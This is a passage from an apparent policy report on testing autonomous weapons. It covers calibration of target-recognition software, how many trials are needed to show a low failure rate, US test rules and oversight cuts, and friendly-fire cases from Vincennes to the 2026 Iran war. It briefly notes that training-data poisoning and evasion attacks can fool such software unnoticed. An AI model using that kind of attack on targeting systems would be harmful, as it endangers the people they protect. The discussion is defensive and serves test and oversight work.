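But a weapon with a 99% threshold would attack only the tracks in the bottom row. The software's confidence scores imply that 1 in 200 of those attacks would be wrong, but the real figure is 1 in 40. If a wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed threat, firing on these tracks does about two and a half times as much expected harm as holding fire. The officer approving the threshold needs to see the results for the tracks that would trigger an attack, because the average can look good even when those results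 are poor.

An average can also hide differences between conditions, because the software's overconfidence in fog may cancel out its underconfidence in sunshine. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of software that combines optical and radar images of the ground, avoided this by measuring cloudy and cloud-free areas separately. Some methods' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than others', and the study's own method was the steadiest under cloud.

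Software can be well calibrated and still useless. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a program that reports a 0.1% chance of hostility for every track is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish hostile tracks from the rest. Calibration also depends on the mix of tracks, so scores that are accurate in a test where half the tracks are hostile will be far too high where hostile tracks are rare.

### What researchers have found

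In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often poorly calibrated, and later work such as *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) cites them for the finding that these networks are overconfident. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, that engineers choose using cases with known answers. This changes the network's confidence but not which answer scores highest. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 10 to 1, so 99% confidence becomes 91%.

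Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration became significantly worse on data unlike the training data. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), this happened even with popular methods for estimating uncertainty, such as combining separately trained networks.

Methods have improved since, but results still vary. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested a new training method on two standard sets of small photographs, with weak to strong distortions. At every level of distortion, the method had a lower calibration error than most rival methods, but this doesn't show that the error was small enough for a weapon. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), deep-learning models were overconfident when they were nearly certain on one dataset but not on the other. An approving officer therefore can't assume either way whether a particular model is overconfident.

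Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, measured the calibration of software that finds people in thermal images taken from drones. The drones flew at 60 to 130 metres, and a person filled on average 0.09% of the picture. The calibration error was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how clearly people stood out from the background. When Zhang and Su added a standard training method meant to improve calibration, the error rose to between 0.068 and 0.076.

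The cause was the definition of a correct detection. The standard method counts a detection as correct only if the box the software draws overlaps the true box enough, usually a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a person is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically scores only 0.30. The training therefore lowered the software's confidence in detections that were essentially right. Of the detections that failed the overlap test and had no other person nearby to confuse them with, 84% counted as correct under a measure based on distance.

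A calibration figure therefore means little unless testers state what they counted as correct. For a weapon, "correct" should mean that the object was a lawful target, and neither of these measures covers that. An average error of about 7 percentage points is also large compared with the difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence, although an average over all confidence levels doesn't show how large the error is at the highest ones.

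*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared calibration methods on MSTAR, a database of 3,671 radar images of targets, using from 10% to 100% of the training data. It describes differences between training and test data as a serious problem for calibration, especially when training data are scarce.

Calibration also covers only the objects that the software reports. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detection programs, on thermal images of drones. Even the best setup missed more than 40% of the drones. It missed more when they were very small, when the background was a cluttered city, and when drone and background were at nearly the same temperature. The choice of training data affected the results more than the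 choice or size of the model. The tests used single frames, and software that tracks objects across frames might recover some of the misses. Still, a defence could have perfectly calibrated scores for the drones it reports and let many others through.

### Why a confident machine can be wrong

Unfamiliar conditions are the best-documented reason a machine's confidence can be wrong. The image software in Maven, the Pentagon system that searches drone footage, initially had representative training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. ARI reports that it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements when Russia invaded Ukraine, so the project needed to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. People checking the output could see that it was poor, but a weapon acting alone might have assigned high confidence to similarly poor output and fired.

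The unfamiliar part of a scene may be the background rather than the target. Zhang and Su point out that warm pavement and vehicles can resemble a person at low resolution, and they found that changing the background behind a figure changed the software's confidence. The pairing of people with backgrounds in the training images also mattered. Where people stood out least, keeping the natural pairing raised the calibration error by 0.023 without reducing detection accuracy, so an acceptance test that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

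As with repeated alarms, the combined confidence can be too high when sensors share an error, even if each sensor is well calibrated on its own. Testers should measure how often the sensors are wrong together, with a separate figure for each condition, such as dusk or heavy rain.

A score can also be out of date. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, so a 99% identification made 20 seconds ago is poor evidence about whatever is now at that spot. Training data go out of date more slowly, as armies repaint vehicles or bring in new ones. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli wants testers to check whether old evidence is still valid after the software version changes.

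Deliberate deception is harder to measure. An enemy might corrupt the training data or alter what the sensors detect during use. ARI notes that if the training data were corrupted, neither the operator nor the system would notice the problem in real time. Testers might not notice either if their test cases came from the same source. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary traffic also puts no upper limit on how often the weapon will fail against an enemy who finds one reliable way to cause a mistake and uses it repeatedly.

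### How many trials show a low failure rate

If a system fails on average once in 100 trials, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without failing is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Testers who see 300 clean trials can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. They cannot conclude that it is as low as 1 in 1,000, let alone zero. As a rule of thumb, testers can rule out, with the same confidence, failure rates above 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

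| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 8 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a system that assesses 50,000 tracks a month will make about five errors in that time, and the chance of a month without any is less than 1%. Some of these errors will be missed threats, and limits on where or when the system may act could prevent some of the others from becoming attacks.

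The arithmetic works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. One dataset that Lenhard and colleagues used contains about 238,000 frames from only 220 recordings. Frames from one recording usually share a drone, a camera and the weather. If each recording counted as one trial, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.4%. The frames are equivalent to somewhere between 220 and 238,000 independent trials.

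Checking the highest confidence levels takes still more data. In the example with three radar alarms, testers would need about 300 tracks that set off all three, every one of them hostile, to show that such tracks are hostile at least 99% of the time. Only about 97 tracks in 100,000 set off three alarms, so they would have to record more than 300,000 tracks of ordinary traffic. They could save time by testing each sensor separately on hostile and harmless tracks and then calculating the combined result, but only if they also had evidence about errors the sensors share.

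Simulation can supply 30,000 trials quickly, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, where problems nobody modelled cannot appear. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges on the web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) adds that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to operational performance. A team can reduce both problems by checking simulated results against live trials, especially in conditions where the simulator predicts trouble.

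### Methods that offer a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence score with a set of possible answers. Engineers take, say, 999 cases that the software did not train on and score how badly the true answer fits each one. They use the 990th lowest score as a cutoff. For a new object, the software lists every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff. The result might be "launcher", or "launcher or lorry" if the software cannot tell the two apart.

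If the new object comes from the same source as the 999 cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the set will contain the true answer at least 99% of the time. This holds even if the network's confidence is badly calibrated, though the sets then tend to be longer and less useful. A weapon could hold fire unless every answer in the set was a permitted target.

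The 99% is an average over all objects, so it may not hold for the ones the weapon attacks. The sensor in the running example classifies 99% of tracks correctly, yet only 9% of its alarms are real. Engineers can partly solve this by choosing the cutoff from harmless objects alone, which limits how often a harmless object gets a set containing only hostile answers. To keep that rate to 1 in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 harmless cases, so the method still requires large tests.

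The more serious difficulty is that conformal prediction assumes new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration methods also struggle when this assumption fails. It routinely fails in war, because the front moves into a different landscape, the enemy brings new equipment, and people change their behaviour once they learn what the weapon attacks. Some versions of conformal prediction correct for a known change in conditions, and others adjust after mistakes. But an army may not know how conditions have changed, or may learn about a mistake too late.

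Engineers can also watch for a loss of calibration after the system enters service. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a chart that accumulates evidence of a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes, much as Wald's test accumulates evidence about a track. In simulations, the chart raised an alarm much sooner when the forecasts were miscalibrated than when they were well calibrated. One case study in the paper used a classifier trained on 40,000 images that included no birds or aircraft, to see how the chart would respond when these appeared later.

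This kind of monitoring requires knowing the true answers. An air defence unit may eventually learn that a track was an airliner, but an army that destroys a vehicle behind enemy lines may never learn who was inside. Software can monitor whether incoming images look different from the training data without knowing the true answers, but this cannot show whether the confidence scores are still accurate.

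### What US test rules require

The main American rules on this kind of testing are in DoD's Manual 5000.101 (2024). They cover operational testing, which takes place in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

The manual's strongest safeguard is an independent test dataset. Developers must not see it, and it must not share any examples with the data they used for training or tuning. It must include both familiar and new cases, so that testers can measure how well the software performs as conditions change. Test organisations must also consider how closely the data match the real operating environment.

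The manual also requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning and attempts to evade the AI. After fielding, test organisations must make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly. They must also support measures such as automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as metrics, but not calibration. Precision is the proportion of positive identifications that are correct. In the table of 10,000 tracks, precision at the 99% threshold would be 97.5%, so an officer who saw that figure would know that the weapon fell short of 99%. But a precision figure applies to only one threshold and one mix of tracks. If commanders can adjust the threshold, they need calibration results for the whole range of settings. The manual lets each programme add its own metrics, so a programme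 manager could require these results without waiting for a new edition.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. ARI cites reports that American forces already used Claude, a generative language model, within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. That use supported human decisions, but it shows that the military can adopt such software well before the test procedures are ready.

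### When an update should trigger new tests

DoD leaves programme managers to set the criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational tests. The manual lists changes that may call for re-evaluation, including new sensors, new data and a changing threat. It also notes that training a network twice on the same data can produce different models. The 30,000 clean trials of the original network are therefore not enough on their own to show that a retrained one is reliable.

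The following triggers would be reasonable, based on which evidence each change puts in doubt.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Error rates and calibration | Compare it with the old version, then run new trials |
| Same model compressed or moved to a different processor | Whether its outputs are still the same | Compare outputs on recorded data |
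| New sensor or image filter | Everything measured with the old one | Run new trials with the new equipment |
| New region or new enemy equipment | Whether the test data resemble real use | Run local trials before allowing automatic fire |
| Lower firing threshold | Accuracy at the newly permitted scores | Check calibration in that range |

Engineers who update a model every month cannot repeat 30,000 live trials each time. Differential testing, which the manual mentions, partly solves this. Testers run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and examine the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose the old version had no failures in 30,000 trials, and the two versions agree on another 30,000 independent tracks. The old version's failure rate and the rate of disagreement are then each probably below 1 in 10,000, so testers can be at least 90% confident that the new version's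 failure rate is below 2 in 10,000.

The second test is much cheaper because it doesn't require knowing the tracks' true identities. But it cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, and each update adds to the uncertainty, so after several updates a team would need fresh trials using tracks whose identities are known.

In the Modern War Institute essay, Oktenli suggests a stricter safeguard during a mission, which links each permission to act with the sensor data, software version and target track that justified it. If any of these changes before the machine acts, the permission should not carry over automatically. This would prevent updated software from acting under an approval based on the older version's performance.

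### The office that checks the testing

The armed services' own test agencies run most operational trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, independently oversees the testing of major weapons and must approve any exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for systems on the office's oversight list.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, in the DoD memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In the memorandum, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and an obstacle to getting the best systems to troops quickly. He expected the cuts to save $300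 million a year.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the number of authorised civilian posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from about two before the cut to nearly four after the partial recovery. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing.

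GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in areas where they lacked expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a gap in electronic warfare, which matters because jamming and false signals are among the hardest conditions for an autonomous weapon. The office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

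According to the same article, the audit identified a risk but did not confirm that troops had received a weapon with an undetected fault. The services can still run good tests without a large central office, but independent reviewers are especially useful when a programme is rushed and its managers have reasons to accept a small or convenient test. Of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to fielding, only 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026.

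A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

People outside the government have also lost a regular public account of which weapons failed their tests and why. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) states that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them.

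## Engagements that went wrong and what each showed

Tests can only predict how a weapon will behave in combat. After some engagements that went wrong, official investigators compared the recorded sensor data with what the crew had believed at the time. Most of these cases involve air defences. The question in each case is whether a higher evidence threshold, another sensor, a narrower engagement envelope or a longer veto window would have prevented the harm. The veto window is the time a supervising person has to stop an engagement the machine has announced.

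### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by Iran's airlines and air force. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes.

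The radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away and tracked it accurately. The airliner climbed steadily at about 380 knots, stayed inside a civilian air corridor and transmitted the code that the control tower had assigned to it. One reading was misleading because an operator checking identification codes had left the equipment set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

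Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked aircraft but did not identify them, so it was the crew, not Aegis, who concluded that the airliner was a fighter. They first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile", in line with standing instructions to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

The operator then announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but it remained labeled an F-14. Another operator began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although that operator's own display showed it climbing. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking a display that would also have shown the climb. Captain Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting any signals typical of a fighter, but turned the firing key when it was about 12 miles away.

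Seven minutes and five seconds had passed since the radar first detected the airliner. Rogers had known about a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The false reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

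Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed about 290 people. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent. Fogarty also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

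The senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still closing on the ship, ignoring warnings, and flying low enough to attack even while climbing. If Crowe was right, accurate reports would not have saved the airliner, and the problem was how little evidence the captain needed to treat an ambiguous track as an attacker.

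A later official account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, adds a possible machine cause. It reports that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had found no mix-up of tracks on the data link, so the two accounts do not fully agree.

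The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already concluded from the ship's radar that the aircraft was an airliner, but did not tell Vincennes, assuming it had better information. Another radar would therefore not have solved the problem. A friendly pilot close enough to see the aircraft might have identified it, but Vincennes had no fighter cover.

More time might have helped if somebody had used it to check the altitude, which needed only a glance. But Iranian fighters could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so waiting was risky if the aircraft was hostile.

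The amount of civilian traffic is part of the case for a higher threshold. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, or over 20,000 since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a merchant ship, in February. On those figures alone, a new track was very unlikely to be an attacker. But Iranian fighters had flown against US forces during a battle in April, and Vincennes was now in another battle. Nobody had worked out how much that should raise the estimated probability of an attack.

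A narrower envelope that forbade firing at anything climbing inside a civilian corridor would have protected Flight 655. Fogarty regarded altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. Crowe objected that corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker might well hide in one. The rule would therefore have reduced the risk to airliners but increased the risk to ships.

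### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Radar had tracked both aircraft. The Defense Science Board said the electronic identification system that should have marked them as friendly "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

In these cases the software misidentified the aircraft, classifying one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. It probably made other misclassifications that did not lead to an attack. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), the television reporter Robert Riggs, who was embedded with a battery, describes screens that showed missiles where nothing existed and labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles.

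The crews relied on the classification. The Army had trained them to trust the software, and the batteries operated largely automatically because their designers had planned for heavy missile attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts the time from detection to impact in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds. The operator was nominally in control but in practice "functioned as a witness".

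The two shootdowns killed three aircrew, according to the U.S. Army. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory said that 18% of Patriot engagements were friendly fire and called that rate unacceptable. The figure matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. The other nine were Iraqi missiles.

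The Defense Science Board blamed the identification system, poor links between air defences, and a way of operating that did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Its full report is classified.

The public summary does not give the software's confidence in either classification, so it is unknown whether a higher threshold would have prevented the shootdowns. If an aircraft's track closely matched a missile's, the classification could have passed even a strict test. Another source of information, starting with a working identification system, would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

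A few more seconds would probably not have helped an operator who had nothing to check the label against. ARI bases its proposed five-second minimum partly on studies of drivers retaking control of automated cars. Those drivers needed about three seconds to understand the situation even minimally, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. ARI concedes that the Tornado case does not prove that five seconds would have been enough.

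The physicist Theodore Postol in effect suggested a narrower envelope. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". But the Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as missiles, so a ban on firing at aircraft would not have stopped it from firing. An envelope is a weak safeguard if it depends on the same classification it is supposed to limit.

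Limits based on other information could have worked. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so commanders might have switched off automatic fire against that class of target. That could have prevented one of the two shootdowns. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Such corridors depend on where an object is rather than on how the software classifies it, and they might have prevented both shootdowns if the pilots had stayed inside them.

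### The jet that USS Gettysburg shot down, 2024

Twenty-one years later, the US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just made their first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members who said the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles "earlier than expected".

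On 22 December 2024 the cruiser's sensors picked up F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Business Insider, which saw the Navy's investigation before its release, reports that the crew, rather than an automatic classification, mistook two of the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser fired a missile at each of the two and targeted a third aircraft without firing.

The first missile destroyed the jet it targeted, but both aviators aboard survived without major injury. The second missile passed close enough to shake the other jet, then fell into the sea.

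The title of Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) indicates how quickly this happened. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

The official findings were released on 4 December 2025, according to Janes. In its summary, reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy blames a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up when they think a decision is wrong. The summary lists no technical fault, but Air Force Times, drawing on the full 152 pages, describes a long pattern of failed equipment.

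A higher threshold for firing on objects approaching from the direction of the returning jets would have made sense. After a real missile attack, the crew had good reason to expect more missiles, but the strike group also knew that its own aircraft were returning. The proportion of hostile tracks was therefore likely to fall sharply when the jets arrived. A commander could have suspended permission to fire in the return corridor, as the Defense Science Board had recommended after the Patriot shootdowns.

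A longer veto window would probably have helped too, because people elsewhere in the group were close to recognising the mistake. But if the object had been a real cruise missile, the longer window would have left less time to stop it. Repairing the ship's existing equipment and sharing the carrier's flight information look more useful than adding another sensor.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

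*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the United States' war with Iran. Full official findings are not available for any of these losses.

Three of the four were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were dealing with Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, though many people had assumed that a ground battery fired. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a report, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single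 pilot launched three missiles.

If that report is correct, a pilot made the mistake three times, and the case would be little help in judging automatic air defence. The public statements don't cover what the sensors showed, whether the aircraft exchanged identification signals or how long the pilot had to decide, so there is no sound basis for choosing among the four remedies.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft fired on the jet. Rescuers recovered the pilot. The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026) reports that the other aircraft was a fighter and that Iranian drones and missiles were threatening the area. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) quotes the military's preliminary explanation in its title.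 According to Abraham, the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so comparing incidents across databases will require searching for both terms.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known mistake linked to AI in the Iran war was an American strike on a school in the town of Minab, which killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

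Palantir, which makes the Maven software, disputes that its product was at fault, saying there is no evidence that it was (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. ARI notes that senators had written to Hegseth asking about civilian casualties.

The Minab strike differs from the air defence cases because a school does not move, which leaves people time to check the target. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, a higher confidence threshold might not have helped, since software can match a building to an old target list with high confidence. A recent image and an analyst with time to study it would have been more useful. An envelope that excluded targets without recent confirmation might also have prevented the strike. Only the unpublished findings could show what information the planners had and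 how long they spent on it.

### What automatic defence stopped and what it missed

A fair assessment also has to include the attacks these systems stopped. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot batteries in Iraq had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably against the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

But the Patriots also killed three friendly aircrew. They still saved lives overall if the nine missiles would have killed more than three people, which seems likely. In 1991 a single Scud missile killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Congress's auditors found that a software fault had prevented the Patriot battery there from tracking it (quoted in The Register, 2004). But saving lives overall in 2003 would not excuse the three deaths, because safe return corridors might have prevented them without letting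 any missiles through.

The USS Stark incident shows what can happen when an automatic defence is available but not in use. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter approached the American frigate in the Persian Gulf. According to the formal investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the ship's sensors tracked the fighter constantly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* recounts that the equipment operator also heard the fighter's radar lock on to the ship.

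The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby, so it could not act on any of this. The officer in charge of the watch assumed that the fighter would pass no closer than 11 miles, even though it could carry Exocet missiles with a range of 38 miles. The crew prepared to collect data for a routine report. One weapons post was vacant, and the technician responsible for the Phalanx had left on personal business.

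The fighter turned towards Stark at 30 miles, and less than five minutes later two Exocet missiles hit the ship, which had not fired a weapon. The attack killed 37 sailors. The first missile failed to explode, but its burning fuel did more damage than the second missile's warhead.

The investigation found that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Putting the Phalanx gun in automatic mode would have been an obvious precaution, since it could have ignored the fighter and fired only if a missile came at the ship. That might not have been enough, because the ship never turned to a position from which the Phalanx could fire, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports. A longer veto window or a higher threshold for firing would not have helped a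 crew that did not expect an attack.

The deaths aboard Stark affected what happened aboard Vincennes the following year. After the attack on Stark, commanders in the Gulf received new rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. After missing a threat, the Navy had in effect lowered its threshold for firing, which put airliners at more risk.

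Something similar might have happened in Kuwait in 2026. On 1 March an Iranian drone got past the defences at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, according to an Army investigation described in the Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). The three F-15Es were shot down the next morning. No published finding connects the two events, but a force that has just failed to stop a real attack has an obvious reason to fire sooner.

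### Comparing human and machine causes

The Vincennes and Patriot cases seem to call for opposite remedies. Aboard Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude but people reported the wrong one, which suggests that crews should rely more on the machine. The Patriot crews did rely on the machine, and its classification was wrong. A general rule to trust the computer, or one to trust the crew's own judgment, would have prevented one of these disasters and made the other more likely.

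In both the Vincennes and Patriot cases, nobody checked the claim that led to the firing against a separate source beforehand. The Vincennes adviser could have looked at a display, and the captain of Sides could have spoken up. A Patriot crew often had no good second source. People tend to accept a machine's output, which makes such checks less likely, but they also accept what other people tell them, as the Vincennes adviser did.

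Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat but allows that they may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and structured airspace. These cases suggest caution even there. The airspace over the Gulf was structured, with marked corridors and assigned codes, but airliners, friendly jets and possible attackers all used it, sometimes on similar paths.

We cannot tell from these cases whether people or machines make more mistakes, because investigators examine disasters much more often than correct decisions to hold fire. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft a crew or a computer nearly attacked. The armed forces also investigated themselves in most of these cases, which is a reason to treat Fogarty's finding of no negligence with some care.

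| Case | Human and organisational causes | Machine and equipment causes | Change most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Crew did not expect an attack; weapons posts empty; ship did not turn | Automatic tracker on the air-search radar out of order | Phalanx in automatic mode, with the ship turned so it could fire |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | False reports of a descent; nobody checked them; every Iranian track assumed hostile | Misleading identification reading; altitude missing from the main display; disputed track-number change | A check of the altitude before firing, or protection for climbing aircraft in civilian corridors |
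| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Not established here | Software fault prevented tracking | Corrected software |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Training to trust the software; little operator control | Aircraft classified as missiles; poor identification system and links | Working identification and safe return corridors |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Too little joint training; nobody forcefully challenged the decision | Failed equipment | A protected return corridor and an earlier warning |
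| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Possibly one pilot's mistake; unconfirmed | Not public | Unknown |
| Minab school, 2026 | Reportedly outdated intelligence and ignored warnings | Role of the software disputed | Probably a fresh check of the target |
| F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026 | Another US aircraft fired on it; reason not public | Not public | Unknown |

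## Who must approve the system before it is fielded

US policy exempts most supervised defences from a special review of their autonomy. The Patriot air defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had operators who could in principle have stopped them, so a similar system would probably not need the review if the Pentagon bought it today. A drone that searches for its own targets would need approval from three senior officials before development, and again from three before troops received it.

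### Which systems need senior review

Under the 2023 edition of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapon systems generally need approval before formal development and again before fielding. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use. This includes prototypes, so a weapon labelled experimental still needs the second approval if troops will use it on operations.

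The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, sign both the approval before development and the approval before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees what the Pentagon buys, also signs the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports these officials.

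Four kinds of use are exempt: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence of places or vehicles with people in them, supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal, non-physical force such as jamming. The last three exemptions apply only when the target is equipment.

| Proposed system | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft a pilot chose | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
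| Supervised gun that shoots at missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | Defends people against a sudden attack |
| The same gun with no operator able to stop it | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
| Supervised gun that shoots at people approaching a base | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed boat from drones | No | Defends an uncrewed vessel |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
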